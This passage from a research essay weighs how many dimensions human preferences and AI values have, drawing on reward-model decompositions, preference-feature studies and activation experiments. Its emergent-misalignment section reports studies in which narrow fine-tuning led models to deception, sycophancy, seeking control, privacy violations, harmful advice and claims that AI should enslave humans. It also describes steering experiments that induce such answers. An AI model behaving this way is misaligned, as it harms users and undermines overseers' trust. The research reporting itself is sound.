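With the smaller reward model, the first component picked the better response on 73.5% of pairs in a general benchmark, about the same as a single scoring rule trained on the labels (73.3%). Later components did well on narrower criteria. One was right on 96% of pairs that tested humor, compared with 69% for the trained rule. Most of the best components were among the first 40, and adding more components stopped helping after about 100.

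These components mostly describe how the responses differ and contain little information about what people want. If a rater had chosen the other response, z would become −z, but PCA uses the products of pairs of its entries, which would stay the same. The labels can therefore affect the components only through the average difference, which the method subtracts. The labels matter more afterward, when the researchers choose and weight the components.

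Much of the benefit also came from simply having many scoring rules to combine. Luo and colleagues fitted weights to five examples of each of five criteria. With the smaller reward model, accuracy rose from 71.4% for the single trained rule to 90.0% for 100 components. Using 100 random rules instead gave 84.8%, almost three-quarters of that gain. With the larger model, the better kind of random rule achieved about a third of the gain.

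The fitted weights show which criteria rely on the same components. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and for linguistic creativity, while those for scientific rigor correlated at −0.46 with those for ordinary chat. Many pairs were nearly uncorrelated. These correlations are between weights rather than people's ratings, but they suggest that storytelling, humor and linguistic creativity amount to fewer than three independent criteria.

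A dimension's share of the variation doesn't show how much it affects choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model suggest reasons for choosing one option over another, then condensed the reasons into named dimensions such as privacy. For chatbot responses, 15 named dimensions captured 6% of the variation in the numbers that represent the text, while the best possible 15 directions would have captured about 43%. For moral dilemmas and movies, ten named dimensions captured about 14–17%. Yet in experiments with about 450 people each, using these dimensions to guide a preference model improved its predictions of choices it hadn't seen.

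### Named features in preference data

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) looks for the reasons behind preference labels, using 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4o guessed why each voter had preferred the winner, producing 4,469 different reasons. The researchers merged these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Those 21 contain more than 89% of the original reasons. Clarity applied to 48% of comparisons, thoroughness to 39% and accuracy to 29%.

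As a check, 50 people looked at some of the comparisons and chose likely reasons from a list, picking "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. But they were explaining strangers' votes, so this shows that the reasons were plausible without establishing that the voters had them.

The number 21 depends on the cutoff, which excludes a reason that matters in only one conversation in 200, however serious it is. The categories are also broad. Clarity covers 474 of the original reasons, and a preference for concise answers involves different things in programming and in the arts. A developer who asked for "clarity" would still have to specify what it means in each setting.

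*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons behind preferences in the data instead of guessing at them. It trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between responses in seven preference datasets, with 32 features per dataset and about four active in a typical pair. Another model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis." Predicting labels from these features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance, and adding more features barely helped. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied a similar method to six datasets and found that 5–10 concepts account for much of the signal about preferences.

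These numbers are small, but the studies left a lot out. A third of the reward model's improvement remained unexplained. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because their representation of text was unlikely to capture correctness. The count therefore largely excludes accuracy, a high priority for most developers.

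Preference data can also reveal a preference only if the two responses differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. People varied widely on the two main dimensions researchers use to compare values around the world, but all 21 models leaned toward secular values and self-expression. If both responses in every pair lean the same way, the labels don't show which way a rater leans, and an analysis of them would miss a dimension on which people differ a lot.

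### One shared direction

The number of ways in which people differ from each other is separate from the complexity of what they share. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured the differences. They scored responses with

reward for user u = e · V(w + δᵤ),

where e is the list of numbers representing a response, V contains up to 20 directions, w holds the weights that everyone shares, and δᵤ holds user u's deviations from them. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves one direction for the whole population.

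On data from 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared direction raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Adding each person's deviation from that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new users, the researchers fitted the deviations to between 5 and 50 comparisons per person. This never beat the shared direction alone, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points worse. The experiment is close to the bottleneck essay's test, but it found no useful gain in accuracy, so it couldn't show where gains level off.

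Strong individual preferences would probably have shown up, because planting an artificial one in another dataset raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Weaker ones could have been missed. Movva and colleagues found one such difference in the same comparisons, where most people preferred lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only that preference for each person improved predictions by up to 1.1 points on a 100-point scale after 16 conversations.

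Even a single shared direction consists of many numbers, 4,096 in this experiment. If everyone agreed on the same 1,000 rules, their preferences would not differ along any dimension, but a developer would still have to teach the model all 1,000 rules.

Accuracy at predicting choices can also level off well before an analysis has found every dimension. Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people whose preferences involved ten concepts. A single direction, which some people rewarded and others penalized, predicted 89% of choices, and accuracy stopped improving at about four.

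### Four components inside a model

The bottleneck essay's other main source, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), compares the original Llama-3.2-1B with the version trained to follow instructions. For 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the original model with those of the trained model and measured how much this increased the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Using all of a layer's activations increased the gap by 160.3 on average, and using only their four largest components increased it by 161.6.

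The study gives conflicting figures for how much of the variation these four components cover, about 15% in the text and a variance ratio of 0.986 in the results. If they cover nearly all of it, it isn't surprising that they reproduce nearly all of the effect. The trained version had also learned from example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. The study also covers only one pair of small models.

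Even a solid result of this kind wouldn't limit the model to four properties, because the four values can change with every prompt and every word. Similarly, a loudspeaker cone can play any piece of music by moving back and forth along a single line.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on bad examples provides striking evidence that behavioral properties change together. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, and its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. This spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

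*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original results, in which training on 6,000 code examples led to misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

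Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models and with many kinds of training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong advice in several fields, rewards for exploiting flaws in a task, and even harmless data such as unusual aesthetic preferences. A rank-1 adapter is enough to produce the effect. The paper notes that most of these studies reduce their results to one score from a small set of questions, which can hide differences.

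Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They used 3,202 test prompts and excluded those on the same subject as the training data. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. Some models trained on bad answers had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but very different patterns across the eight behaviors. If misconduct had only one dimension, models with the same overall rate would also have similar rates of each behavior. Similarly, in earlier work they cite, training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

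The base model partly determines where misconduct spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many personas, or kinds of speaker, and bad examples strengthen a malicious one. A second is based on the intent the examples imply, and a third on the training process itself.

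Nadaf tested the persona explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one as carefully cautious, so differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four strongest directions of difference for each of four unrelated subjects and compared the subspaces they span. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore had a shared representation of reckless speakers before any harmful training.

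Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout training on bad examples, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that these directions cause the misaligned answers in this model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the intervention didn't separate that behavior from the broader misalignment. In a separate test, training on insecure code and training on its educational version produced similar rates of misaligned answers, so the original contrast between the two datasets did not appear.

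Some reported features of emergent misalignment may be artifacts of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in the same Qwen model using risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. The results suggest that an apparent change in character in an evaluation can be a change in answer length.

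### Spreading good conduct

The same mechanism might let a developer teach good conduct broadly from a few examples. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to be helpful and trained it further on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe responses from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model wrote the safe responses by following one of four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or subordination to humans.

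All of the narrowly trained models became safer on a general benchmark, even in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. For example, models trained on harassment became safer on requests about weapons. Because the benchmark consists of harmful requests, a general habit of refusing could explain much of the improvement. The results don't show that good conduct also spreads to accuracy, tact or fairness.

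A second test suggests that the models learned more than refusal. They tended to endorse the ethical beliefs of the constitution their training examples were based on. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses in one category agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. The constitutions also differed in how well their effects generalized, and the best one for broad training was not always the best for narrow training.

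### From directions to properties

A few directions can control a lot of behavior without being a short description of it. This is the elephant objection to the bottleneck essay. Someone who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing about them from the number that sets a model's "elephant" direction. Similarly, a single direction for "good" works only because the model already has a concept of goodness.

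The reader who had cited emergent misalignment as evidence for low-dimensional values conceded part of this, and now argued that the concept's content lies in the weights that the direction activates, so it can't be larger than the model. A network with 8 billion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in that space. This is true, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, which would take about 180 billion labels to convey at 0.36 bits per label. The concept may be far smaller, but the model's size doesn't show that it is small enough to teach from scratch.

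Nadaf's experiment fits the elephant objection well, because the training only had to strengthen a distinction the model could already make. Training on good examples can work the same way if the model's concept of good conduct matches the developer's.

Components that explain little variation can matter most. Suppose half of a model's responses use a list and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous drug dose. If we record each feature as 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 for lists and about 0.001 for dangerous doses, so an analysis of variation would give lists about 250 times as much weight. But if a dangerous dose does 1,000 times as much harm as an unwanted list, dangerous doses do twice as much harm overall. An analysis that kept only enough components to cover 95% of the variation could easily discard the one for dangerous doses.

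Luo and colleagues found possible signs of this problem. The fitted weights were concentrated on the first few components for ordinary chat but spread much more evenly for safety. With the smaller reward model, no single component matched the trained scoring rule on safety, although at least one did on every other criterion. Evenly spread weights may only mean that no component was much better than the rest. Either way, a developer who kept only the first few components would have little assurance about safety.

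### What coupling gives and costs

When properties move together, a developer needs less information to choose among the combinations that remain, but can't choose the others. Suppose a developer can adjust a model only by moving it along m directions, with the same setting for every prompt, and each of k yes-or-no properties appears once the model crosses a flat boundary. With one direction, the model moves along a line and crosses at most k boundaries, so at most k + 1 combinations can occur. With m directions, the maximum is

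C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m),

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties from k. For 20 properties, this gives:

| Directions | Possible combinations | Share of all combinations | Bits to choose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.002% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 0.6% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 616,666 | 59% | 19.2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 20 |

With four directions, the developer needs 12.6 bits instead of 20 but can produce only 6,196 combinations of properties, less than 1% of the total. The reduction is useful if the desired combination is among them, but otherwise more labels won't help, because the developer can't set the properties separately.

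Unwanted changes can accompany wanted ones in this way. A developer who used Del Pinal and colleagues' examples to train a model to refuse harassment would also shift its views on ethics. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost accuracy, and Ong and colleagues measured side effects of steering.

Training is more flexible than this calculation assumes, because it can make a model behave differently on different prompts. It can also weaken a coupling directly if the labels that produce it are corrected. Movva and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) strongly favored responses that complied with harmful requests over refusals. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this difference was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on safety rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance was 25%, while its other scores stayed about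 the same.

The savings from coupling shrink quickly when there are exceptions. Suppose a developer wants either a formal adviser or a friendly companion, and this choice correctly predicts each of 20 yes-or-no wishes 90% of the time. The choice takes 1 bit, and each wish still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty because it might be an exception. If the exceptions are independent, the total is 10.4 bits, compared with 20 for unrelated wishes. At 0.36 bits per label, the developer needs at least 29 labels, compared with 56 for unrelated wishes and three if there were no exceptions.
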